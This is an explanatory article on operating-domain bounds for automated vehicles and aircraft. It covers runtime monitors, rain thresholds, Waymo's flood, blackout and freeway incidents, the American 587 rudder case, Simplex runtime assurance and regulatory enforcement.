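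| Correct approach, in fog | Passes: it receives no weather data | Rejects: the image looks unfamiliar | Passes: the internal values look normal |
| Correct approach on a clear day, but the software picks out a taxiway | Passes: the position is correct | Passes: the image looks familiar | Rejects: the internal values look unusual |

Dario and colleagues trained a small neural network on computer-generated images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The out-of-distribution monitor compared four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor checked whether values near the network's output fell within the ranges recorded during correct detections.

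The network made an error on 20.2% of the images under a strict rule for how closely it had to outline the runway. All figures in the next table are percentages of the 2,212 images. The last column gives the errors a filter would catch on average by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
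| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected about 41% of all images. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images they accepted. Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement one another because the combined gain nearly matches the sum of the separate gains. That is weak evidence, since random filters would also catch more errors together than separately. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor did much better than chance. The ODD monitor's poor score is less serious than it looks, because its purpose is to keep the aircraft in the conditions it was designed for, whether or not the network would fail outside them.

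A second experiment added fog, blur, noise and extra brightness to the images but left the position data unchanged. The declared ODD excluded fog, but the ODD monitor had no weather data and could not detect it. In the thickest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught nearly all of these errors, but it rejected 95% of the images, most of which the network had handled correctly.

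The out-of-model-scope monitor did poorly on badly degraded images. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and this monitor caught only about one in 17 of those failures, while the out-of-distribution monitor caught them all. But under a moderate "frosted" blur, the out-of-distribution monitor caught only about one in six errors. Dario and colleagues think there are still too many false alarms for safety-critical use.

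### Turning doubt into a number

A camera image may show that fog is likely but not certain. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) include such conditions in a confidence score for a self-parking car. They use a Bayesian network, which links variables through tables of probabilities. The network combines the observed weather, light and speed with evidence about the training data, the tests and the detector's uncertainty. They estimate this uncertainty by running the detector repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary.

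A simplified example shows how doubt about the weather affects the score. Suppose a detector finds 98% of pedestrians in clear air and 80% in fog. If the probability of fog is *p*, its expected success rate is:

0.98(1 − *p*) + 0.80*p* = 0.98 − 0.18*p*

With a 30% chance of fog, the rate is 92.6%. If the car needs a rate of at least 90%, it has to respond once the chance of fog exceeds 44%, well before fog is certain.

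Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe their software as a proof of concept. Experts supply the initial probabilities, so the score depends on their judgement until operating data correct it.

The method can also use simulated drives to revise the ODD's limits, but an engineer should check the results, as the published rules show. Taking the units as the paper gives them, one pair of rules lets the car exceed 56 km/h in heavy rain when visibility is 2,615 metres or less, but not when visibility is better. Under some lighting conditions, one rule puts a car doing 60 km/h in lighter rain inside its ODD and another puts it outside.

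### Slow down, hand over or stop?

A vehicle that predicts it will leave its bounds may be able to avoid doing so by slowing down, as the bus did in the shower. Otherwise, a driverless vehicle needs outside help or has to stop. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) compares two kinds of help for automated trucks. A remote driver can take over the steering and pedals while the truck is moving, for example before it reaches roadworks. A remote assistant only advises the automated system, and in the paper's analysis the truck has to stop first, which may disrupt traffic.

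The comparison favours remote driving in several situations, but it is an analysis rather than a trial, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. Remote driving also requires a faster and more reliable connection, so the vehicle must monitor network coverage too and still be able to stop by itself if the connection fails.

After a fault, the choice between driving on and stopping depends on what still works. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) models this for a Level 4 vehicle with eight sensors. To continue in a degraded mode, the vehicle must keep at least 70% of its reference perception performance and 90% of its control performance. To stop safely, it needs only 50% for perception and 80% for control.

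The modelled vehicle failed six checks when it had to keep driving after sensor faults. It fell furthest below the requirement when its radar failed in fog. The model assumes that fog reduces radar to 90% of its clear-weather performance, laser sensors to 60% and cameras to 45%, so this fault removes the sensor that fog affects least. The vehicle passed every check when Ferreira and Fallahi changed the policy so that it stopped immediately if its cameras, laser sensors or radar failed.

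These numbers are illustrative assumptions, and the model leaves out the drawbacks of stopping, such as towing and interrupted trips. It also doesn't compare the danger of stopping in a live motorway lane with the danger of driving slowly to the next exit. But the result shows that equipment too weak for continued driving may be adequate for a controlled stop.

A degraded mode also needs its own operating envelope. For example, a vehicle whose radar has failed might be allowed to continue at 40 km/h in clear weather but have to stop if fog appears. Its monitor has to switch to these narrower limits as soon as it detects the fault.

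### How to avoid repeated switching

Rainfall that hovers around a stopping threshold can make a vehicle stop and start repeatedly. Suppose the bus pulls over whenever rainfall exceeds 7 mm/h, a threshold slightly below its declared limit. If four readings a minute apart are 6.9, 7.1, 6.8 and 7.2, the bus stops, sets off and stops again within three minutes.

Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for leaving and returning. The bus could stop above 7 mm/h but set off again only after rainfall had stayed below 5 mm/h for five minutes. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the normal fluctuation in the readings. Both thresholds also have to lie within the declared bound. Raising the stopping threshold to 9 mm/h would reduce unnecessary stops, but it would also let the bus drive in rain outside its ODD.

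With hysteresis, two identical buses can behave differently in the same weather. In steady rain of 6 mm/h, a bus that is already driving may continue, while one that has stopped has to wait. The monitor must therefore store whether the bus has recently left its envelope. The waiting bus loses time, even though it may be able to drive.

UN Regulation No. 157 has a stricter rule for returning to automated driving. After an automatic stop, the driver cannot switch the system back on until the engine has been restarted, even if the original problem lasted only seconds. The regulation also uses a short delay to ignore brief changes, so the system does not have to issue a transition demand unless the driver is out of the seat for more than a second. Such delays need careful testing, because on Qantas Flight 72 a false reading got through just as a 1.2-second hold ended.

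### What a monitor cannot check

An ODD monitor can check a condition only if someone has declared a bound for it and the vehicle can observe it in time. The runway monitor, for example, had no data on fog. A car that detects ice from slipping tyres detects it too late, because it is already on the ice. A thermometer can give an earlier warning, but it would also raise false alarms on cold, dry roads.

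An out-of-distribution monitor might flag a flooded street even without a declared bound for standing water, if the training images contained no floods. It could not flag a hazard that leaves the image unchanged, such as a hole hidden under a familiar-looking puddle. Its alert would show only that the image is unusual, which may not be enough to decide whether the vehicle should slow down, turn round or stop.

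## What happens when a boundary is poorly specified?

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board detected floodwater on the road ahead, slowed down and kept going, because its rules didn't require it to stop for the water. A boundary can also be safe for one car but unsafe for several hundred, or limit each action but not a series of them. It can even be worded so loosely that two careful people disagree about whether a storm falls within it.

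### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

A Waymo car classed water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit as potentially impassable, then drove on at reduced speed, according to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas.

According to the filing, the defect affects "higher speed" roads, where a car may slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Waymo left the cause field blank. Its engineers may have worried that stopping suddenly on a fast road would cause a rear-end collision. If so, slowing down makes sense for a puddle, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control.

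Waymo restricted its service the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. The interim remedy narrowed what Waymo calls the "approved scope of operation". The company used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of encountering a flooded, higher-speed road. It didn't say what speed counts as higher or what risk counts as elevated, so an outsider can't tell whether a given street was excluded on a given evening. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The final remedy was still under development, and NHTSA required an amended report once the remedy was ready.

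As Waymo described it, the interim remedy keeps cars away from places that might be flooded. It doesn't change how a car responds to a flood, so it protects the car only if someone predicts the flood in time.

On 20 May, a storm flooded part of Midtown Atlanta so quickly that an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. Waymo said that it had protections against flooding but that the storm developed too fast. This suggests that the protections relied at least partly on official warnings, which cover whole districts and can come after a particular street has flooded.

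Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and, two days later, in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of weather forecasts. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the suspensions covered six cities by 25 May.

A similar problem arose in San Francisco on 18 November, when 58.7 mm of rain fell on the city centre, close to the average for the whole month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced its fleet before suspending service shortly after 11 am. The mayor still counted at least five cars immobilised on flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour before the company's staff remotely moved her car into the right-hand lane.

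Some of these cars blocked traffic. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one at a flooded junction and another disabled on a flooded stretch of road. It isn't clear which cars stopped to avoid the water and which were disabled by it. The car in April should have stopped, but a car that stops in a traffic lane at the edge of the water still blocks the traffic behind it. Excluding floodwater from the operating envelope therefore only partly solves the problem, because the car also needs somewhere to go out of traffic.

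Waymo restored service the next morning. It acted earlier for the next storm, parking its Bay Area cars at 4 am on 23 November. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists the company's reasons as storm forecasts, unusually high tides and public safety advisories. Waymo also parked its Los Angeles cars on 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026). A city-wide pause doesn't require the company to judge individual streets, but it also stops cars on streets that stay dry.

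### Eight hundred cautious cars

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment.

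The rule is reasonable for a single car, because waiting a few seconds is better than risking a collision in an uncontrolled junction. It had also worked in smaller power cuts. This time, hundreds of cars needed the same help on the same evening. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above their usual number and answers slowed down, so some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped in the middle of the intersection and other drivers had to swerve around them.

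A little arithmetic shows how suddenly such a system can jam. Suppose that *n* cars each drive for *Z* minutes between requests, and that *c* assistants each take *s* minutes to answer one. Working without a break, the assistants answer *c*/*s* requests a minute. If each car waits *R* minutes for its answer, the cars together make *n*/(*Z* + *R*) requests a minute. Once there is always a queue, the two rates must be equal, which gives:

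*R* = *ns*/*c* − *Z*

In an invented example, 20 assistants each need half a minute per request, and each car sends a request once every 10 minutes of driving. The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. With 300 cars, about 29 requests arrive each minute and hardly anyone waits long. With 800 cars, the average wait is 800 × 0.5/20 − 10, or 10 minutes, and half the fleet is stationary at any moment. The assistants can keep only about 400 cars moving, so each additional car adds one more stationary car.

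Waymo has not published the real figures for that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. That may be enough when cars need help independently, but a power cut causes many of them to need help at once.

The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total is an upper limit on the number of long stops at dark signals. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly reported this count of stops as a count of cars, citing more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

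*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed fire crews, and one held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it's hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. But the delay to the ambulance is a documented harm, even though the car may have been cautious in stopping.

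Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 pm, almost an hour after the surge began. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, because cars that had stopped taking passengers still had to get through the dark junctions to park. A fleet needs a larger margin than a single vehicle because eight hundred cars take much longer to leave the streets than one car takes to pull over, so the operator has to act while the queue is still short.

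In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises a related objection to the definition of a minimal risk condition, arguing that SAE should set a minimum standard for it. He thinks Level 3 may describe a car better than Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that these jams are hard to clear if the system treats each vehicle as independent. Somebody may have to free one particular car before the others can move.

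Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. In the invented example, if each car sent one request every 30 minutes of driving, the fleet would send about 26 a minute, and the queue would disappear without more assistants. The company told the utilities commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its new rules. San Francisco disagrees and wants the requirements for emergency plans to increase with fleet size. The city has the better argument, because a rule that worked with a small fleet failed with a large one even though the cars followed it as designed. Waymo isn't the only operator with this problem. Semafor mentions that at least a hundred robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in April 2026.

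### Five full rudder inputs

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 lost its vertical tail shortly after taking off from New York. All 260 people on board the Airbus A300 died, along with five on the ground. The tail broke because the first officer, reacting to turbulence from another aircraft's wake, pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other, five times in all.

US accident investigators examined what pilots understood by manoeuvring speed, and NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) lists flight at or below that speed among the safety issues in the case. According to FAA's *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010), many airline pilots believed that below this speed they could move the controls however they liked without damaging the aircraft. This was true for one full movement in one direction, but the strength rules did not cover repeated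 movements, or full movements of several controls together, at any speed.

Repetition matters because each rudder reversal can make the aircraft's next swing larger. When the pilot applies full rudder, the nose turns to one side and swings past the angle at which it would finally settle. If the pilot reverses the rudder at the end of that swing, the nose has further to travel back and overshoots by more.

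In a simplified model with constant airspeed, the final angle is 1 and the aircraft overshoots by half the distance it has to swing. The first input takes it to 1.5. Reversing the input moves the final angle to 1 on the other side, 2.5 away, so the aircraft overshoots by 1.25 and reaches 2.25. The third swing reaches about 2.6 and the fifth about 2.9, almost twice as far as the first. If the load on the tail rises in proportion to the angle and designers set the limit load by the first swing, the second swing uses up the whole 1.5 safety factor and the third exceeds it.

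The real loads followed a broadly similar pattern. The investigators' findings, published by the FAA (2022), state that the tail fractured at about twice the limit load, which was also above the ultimate load. The tail had been as strong as its certification required. The investigators also found that the first officer tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and that an airline course encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control roll. In a letter with its recommendations, the NTSB named the design of the rudder system and parts of that course as contributing factors. Two board members voted against the order in which the final report lists these factors.

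The pilots' version of the bound included only speed, but the danger also depended on what the pilot had done a moment earlier. An accurate version would have to limit sequences of movements, for example by allowing one full pedal movement but no immediate reversal.

A 2010 FAA rule requires flight manuals for large aircraft to warn that rapid and large alternating control movements may break the structure at any speed, and that full movements of more than one control at once may do the same. A member of the public asked how a pilot was supposed to know what "rapid and large" meant. The FAA replied that the ordinary dictionary meanings were clear enough.

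Twelve years later, the agency had evidence that the warning was not enough. The FAA (2022) noted that pilots still sometimes made several unnecessary rudder reversals and used the rudder more often than expected. It therefore issued a rule requiring new designs of large aircraft with powered rudders to withstand rapid pedal reversals. This moves the boundary further from what pilots actually do, so safety depends less on their staying inside a boundary that many of them had misunderstood.

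### How heavy is heavy rain?

An operator who reads "no service in heavy rain" has to choose a rainfall rate, an averaging time and a place to measure it, and each choice can change whether service is allowed. A pilot can at least feel whether a pedal movement is large.

The British classes that Khastgir set out define light rain as up to 2.5 mm per hour and heavy rain as above 7.6 mm per hour. On 18 November, a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on San Francisco and flooded the streets. Averaged over the whole day, that is 2.4 mm per hour, or light rain. But Infobae reports that the worst downpours came in the morning. If 50 mm fell within six hours, the average for those hours was 8.3 mm per hour, which is heavy rain.

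Averages over shorter periods can differ just as much. A steady morning drizzle of 1 mm/h might be interrupted from 8:20 to 8:30 by a burst of 40 mm/h that soaks the street where a robotaxi is driving but misses the official gauge 3 km away. Both operators in the table have written "no driving when rainfall exceeds 7.6 mm/h".

| How the operator measures rain | Highest reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
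| At the vehicle, averaged over 10 minutes | 40 mm/h | Heavy: stop |
| At the official gauge, averaged over an hour | 1 mm/h | Light: carry on |

Moving the second operator's gauge to the vehicle wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Ten minutes of rain at 40 mm per hour and fifty minutes at 1 mm per hour average 7.5 mm per hour, just below the limit, so an operator using the hourly average could drive throughout the burst. The first operator's average exceeds 7.6 mm per hour within two minutes of the burst's start, but drops back below the limit by 8:39, when the road may still be under water.

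A boundary that defines rain precisely can still fail to exclude floods. The depth of water on a road depends on how much rain has already fallen, how fast the drains can carry it off and, near the coast, the tide. World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reports a warning from San Francisco's mayor that high tides could flood low-lying streets with little or no rain. A limit on rainfall would keep every robotaxi in service on such a day. A limit on the depth of standing water would address the hazard more directly, but only if the car could estimate the depth before driving in.

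### Wording, sensing and fallback

The repairs in these cases acted on different parts of a bound.

| Repair | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Waymo excluded roads and times with an elevated flood risk | Wording |
| The FAA required a clearer warning in flight manuals | Wording |
| An operator adds an averaging time and a place to "heavy rain" | Wording |
| Waymo set an alert for a surge in requests about dark signals | Sensing |
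| Waymo marks blacked-out regions for its cars | Sensing |
| Waymo gives urgent requests for help priority | Fallback |
| The FAA required tails that withstand rapid pedal reversals | None of these: it strengthens the aircraft |

Waymo could change its wording within hours because it owned every affected car and could stop sending them to certain places. Such a repair is attractive mainly because it is fast, but it depends on somebody else noticing when the new wording applies, as in Atlanta.

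Better sensing would have helped the car in Atlanta, which needed local information before the official warning arrived. The car in San Antonio had detected the water, so it needed a different fallback instead, such as stopping short of the flood and turning into a side street. Fallbacks are probably the slowest of the three to repair, because engineers have to find a safe manoeuvre for a fast road with traffic behind the car. This may be why Waymo still had no final remedy in May, though the company hasn't explained the delay.

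The power cut shows that fixing one part of the system can make fixing another less urgent. Cars that know about the blackout send fewer requests, so fewer of them need the fallback. But if the mobile network failed along with the power, neither the marker nor the assistants could reach the cars, and the outcome would depend on what each car did on its own. Smith raised this possibility for the December blackout, although Waymo's account shows that its assistants stayed in contact.

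### What to do about conditions nobody listed

Fixing one gap in a boundary doesn't cover the next unlisted condition, so the writer still has to choose whether unlisted conditions are excluded by default (restrictive) or allowed (permissive). According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), ASAM OpenODD lets a writer set this default for the whole description or for single attributes.

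Waymo's autumn pauses suggest the drawbacks of forbidding driving by default. The pauses worked much like such a default because no car drove until the company had reason to think the streets were clear, although strictly the company decided on each one. Between 18 November and 1 December it halted service three times in two Californian regions. By the start of the second pause, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, although the danger from the tides remained. A pause can also remove transport when people need it most. While Waymo's service was paused in Los Angeles, Uber offered free rides to and from emergency shelters.

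The permissive default keeps the service running, but problems may not become clear until they cause an incident, as Waymo's record shows. The flood problem first became clear when a car ended up in the water, and the confirmation problem when cars blocked city streets. Nobody in the cars was reported hurt in either case, which is partly luck.

The choice depends on how the two kinds of loss compare. If *C* is the loss from a cancelled trip and *H* is the loss from a car stranded in floodwater, driving is worthwhile only while the chance of a stranding per trip is below *C*/*H*. If a stranding is as bad as 1,000 cancelled trips, then by the rule of three the company would need about 3,000 trips in those conditions without a stranding to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below one in 1,000. It can't collect those trips under a strict ban, which is a good reason to ban only public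 service and allow testing with a trained person at the wheel. Waymo took a similar approach to snow. It opened in Denver in September 2026 while still testing its vehicles in winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*.

Setting a permit-or-forbid default for each attribute is better than applying one rule to all of them. An operator can reasonably permit an unfamiliar kind of street furniture and record how the cars handle it. It should forbid conditions, such as power cuts and storms, in which a single encounter can flood a car or the whole fleet would meet the same difficulty at once.

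If a rule forbids any unlisted condition, a car that meets one before a trip stays in its depot, out of the way. During a trip, however, the rule may stop the car in a traffic lane, and several hundred others may stop for the same reason. A company that forbids by default therefore has to decide, before it sends out the fleet, where all those cars will go if this happens.

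## Who should enforce the bounds: the system or an outsider?

Waymo itself decided when to take its cars off flooded streets. On 11 November 2026, California made a similar decision for the company, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways, where they had repeatedly entered closed lanes. A vehicle's own software, a separate monitor, the operator's control centre and a regulator can all enforce a bound, but they have different information and react at different speeds.

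| Enforcer | What it knows | How fast it acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own judgement | Everything its sensors detect, and its own next move | Fractions of a second | The error that takes it out of bounds can also hide the breach |
| A separate monitor in the same machine | A few values, such as speed and position | Fractions of a second | It may share a faulty sensor with the system, or have no rule for the hazard |
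| The operator's control centre | Reports from the whole fleet, forecasts, planned road closures | Seconds to days | Too many cars may need help at once, and the company loses money when it stops them |
| A regulator | Permit documents, incident reports, complaints from police and the public | Days to years | It may hear of a problem late, or lack the data to judge it |

In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead cleared, the car set off without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. The software had detected the order to stop but did not keep following it while the officer was out of view. A separate monitor could have held the car until it detected a new signal, but the monitor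 would first have had to recognise the officer.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers who cannot prove that a complex controller is safe can surround it with simpler parts that they can check, an approach called runtime assurance. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, the Simplex design, in the 1990s. In this design, a controller that nobody has verified for every situation does the normal work. It is called "untrusted", though it may well drive better than anything else on board. A trusted component monitors the system's state, and a simple backup controller can take over.

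Several times a second, the monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the system within bounds if the main controller stayed in charge until the next check. If so, the main controller's command goes through; otherwise, a switch hands control to the backup.

This design leaves engineers with less software to verify. A neural network that steers a car may have millions of parameters, and no one can test it on every possible image, but the backup may only have to brake in a straight line. Developers can also replace the network every month without verifying the monitor again, as long as the car's brakes and weight stay the same.

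The standards body ASTM International turned the approach into a standard practice for aircraft, F3269. The first edition, in 2017, covered drones, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. The standard adds a component that checks the sensor data before the monitor uses it, and allows several backups. For example, a drone approaching the edge of its permitted area could try to turn back, then land if that failed.

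American F-16 fighters have a system of this kind, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has not pulled up by the last safe moment, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and makes it climb. Its designers made it wait that long because pilots would probably switch off a system that interrupted ordinary low flying. A robot's safety-rated speed function is simpler because it only stops the arm. Aircraft envelope protection similarly limits the pilot's commands.

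### When the switch has to act

A backup can recover only from some states. A shuttle 2 metres short of a boundary at 36 km/h is still inside its operating envelope, but its brakes can't stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the shuttle is in a smaller set of states, those from which the backup can still keep it inside the envelope.

Suppose the shuttle must not cross a fixed line. Let *v* be its speed, *a* the hardest acceleration that the main controller can command, *b* the braking of the backup and *e* the largest error in the measured position. Let *τ* be the longest delay before the backup's brakes act, including the time between two checks. The main controller may be faulty, so the monitor has to assume that it accelerates as hard as it can until the backup takes over. The switch must act when the measured distance to the line falls to:

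*D* = *e* + *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)² / 2*b*

If the shuttle is moving at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s², *τ* = 0.5 seconds and *e* = 1 metre, it could travel 5.25 metres in half a second and reach 11 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 15.1 metres. Adding the position error gives a *D* of 21.4 metres.

| Change to the example | *D* |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4 m |
| The engineers assume that the controller holds a steady speed | 18.5 m |
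| The shuttle approaches at 5 m/s | 8.25 m |
| A wet road halves the braking to 2 m/s² | 36.5 m |

The steady-speed assumption is risky because a controller that accelerated at the wrong moment could take the shuttle 2.9 metres over the line. A switch set for a dry road would act about 15 metres too late on a wet one. Always using the wet-road figure would be safe, but the backup would take over needlessly on dry days whenever the shuttle drove close to the line at full speed.

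The formula also assumes that the shuttle can stop safely. Runtime assurance needs a verified backup manoeuvre, and there may be no simple one on a busy freeway. It also needs correct measurements, which the protective functions on Qantas Flight 72 did not have.

### Autopilot outside its intended roads

With driver assistance, the driver can also enforce the bounds. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said in its manual that the steering function was for limited-access roads, but the car let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In 2017 the NTSB, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

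The other five told the NTSB what they were doing about it, but by early 2020 Tesla had not formally replied. By then another Tesla driver had died after hitting a crossing lorry, in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told the investigators that ODD limits did not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, because the driver determines where it is acceptable to use them. The NTSB disagreed, and listed Tesla's failure to limit the system among the factors that contributed to the crash, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking for such limits.

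Tesla's position has some merit, because an attentive driver can notice roadworks that are missing from any map. But SAE gives Level 2 features a limited ODD, and a car with a map and a satellite position can usually detect whether it is on a motorway. The driver is also a weaker safeguard than Tesla's argument implies, because a system that steers well for hours gives people a reason to stop paying attention.

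NHTSA had the power to act. In December 2023, after the agency investigated Autopilot and concluded that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars, though it disagreed with the analysis. The new software added warnings and checks, including some for drivers who used the steering function away from limited-access highways, but it still let them use it there.

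NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. It judged Tesla's checks on driver attention too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the new software had crashed and drivers could easily reverse some of the changes.

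More than six years passed between the NTSB's recommendation and the recall. The NTSB, an independent body, had the clearest view of the problem but could only make recommendations. The agency that could demand a recall took years to build its case.

### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote, lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the cars and staff had better information about closures.

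On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade recalls a ride that month in which his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights. Police chased it until it left the highway.

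Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 driving systems. According to the filing, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A separate monitor might have helped with the second problem by refusing any path between cones, whatever else the software was trying to avoid. It would have done little about the first if it relied on the same faulty recognition.

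The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more if a car did enter a zone. The company finished updating its driverless cars on 29 June.

Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June according to NHTSA, but MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the resumption to late July. The company may have driven without paying passengers at first. The filing describes each decision as Waymo's own and mentions no outside approval of the restart. In September, Waymo extended freeway service to Austin.

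The repair did not work. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. He also describes a car that tried to overtake police slowing traffic on a freeway and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating scope on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes. On 9 November three more cars drove into a zone marked with cones, and the company tightened its restrictions again over the next two days.

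California's order took effect on 11 November, although the department didn't announce it until 17 November. It barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state but let its service on ordinary streets continue. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the car that tried to pass the police and three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. It is unclear from published accounts whether the cars near Burlingame were the three cars of 9 November.

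Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The earlier pause in May had been voluntary, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 19 November the company filed a second freeway recall, this time for all 4,488 of its vehicles. On 30 November it was still working on a final remedy, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The state's order mainly changed who decides when driverless freeway service may restart. In June that decision was Waymo's, at least according to its filing. Now the company must give the department evidence that its cars can detect and safely respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the department decides whether the evidence is good enough. The order did not stop the cars much sooner than Waymo would have. Tiền Phong reports that the whole fleet had the interim restrictions by 11 November, the day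 of the order.

### Restrictions by order

In 2023 California responded to the Cruise crash by suspending all of the company's driverless permits. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the state's DMV may also impose narrower restrictions on a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The freeway order is a restriction of this kind.

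A regulator is more likely to use a narrow power than a power that closes a whole business. Waymo could keep running more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets while it worked on the fault. If the department's only choices had been to suspend the permits or do nothing, it might have waited for a collision before acting.

The order is also easy to check. Waymo's restriction of 6 November was meant to keep its cars away from closed lanes, which requires knowing where the closures are. Enforcing a freeway ban takes only a map and the car's position, so it doesn't depend on the recognition software that had failed. Any driver who sees an empty Waymo car on Route 101 can tell that the company has broken the order. But the ban also rules out a lot of safe driving, since most stretches of freeway have no roadworks on a given day.

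Emergency officials have a separate power for hazards that last minutes or hours. A fire chief can send companies an electronic message that closes an area to automated vehicles. Each company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, and no more of its cars may enter. A car at the centre of a closed area 600 metres across would need about 54 seconds to drive out at 20 km/h. If the company used its full two minutes, the car would leave almost three minutes after the message arrived. In a traffic jam it would take much longer.

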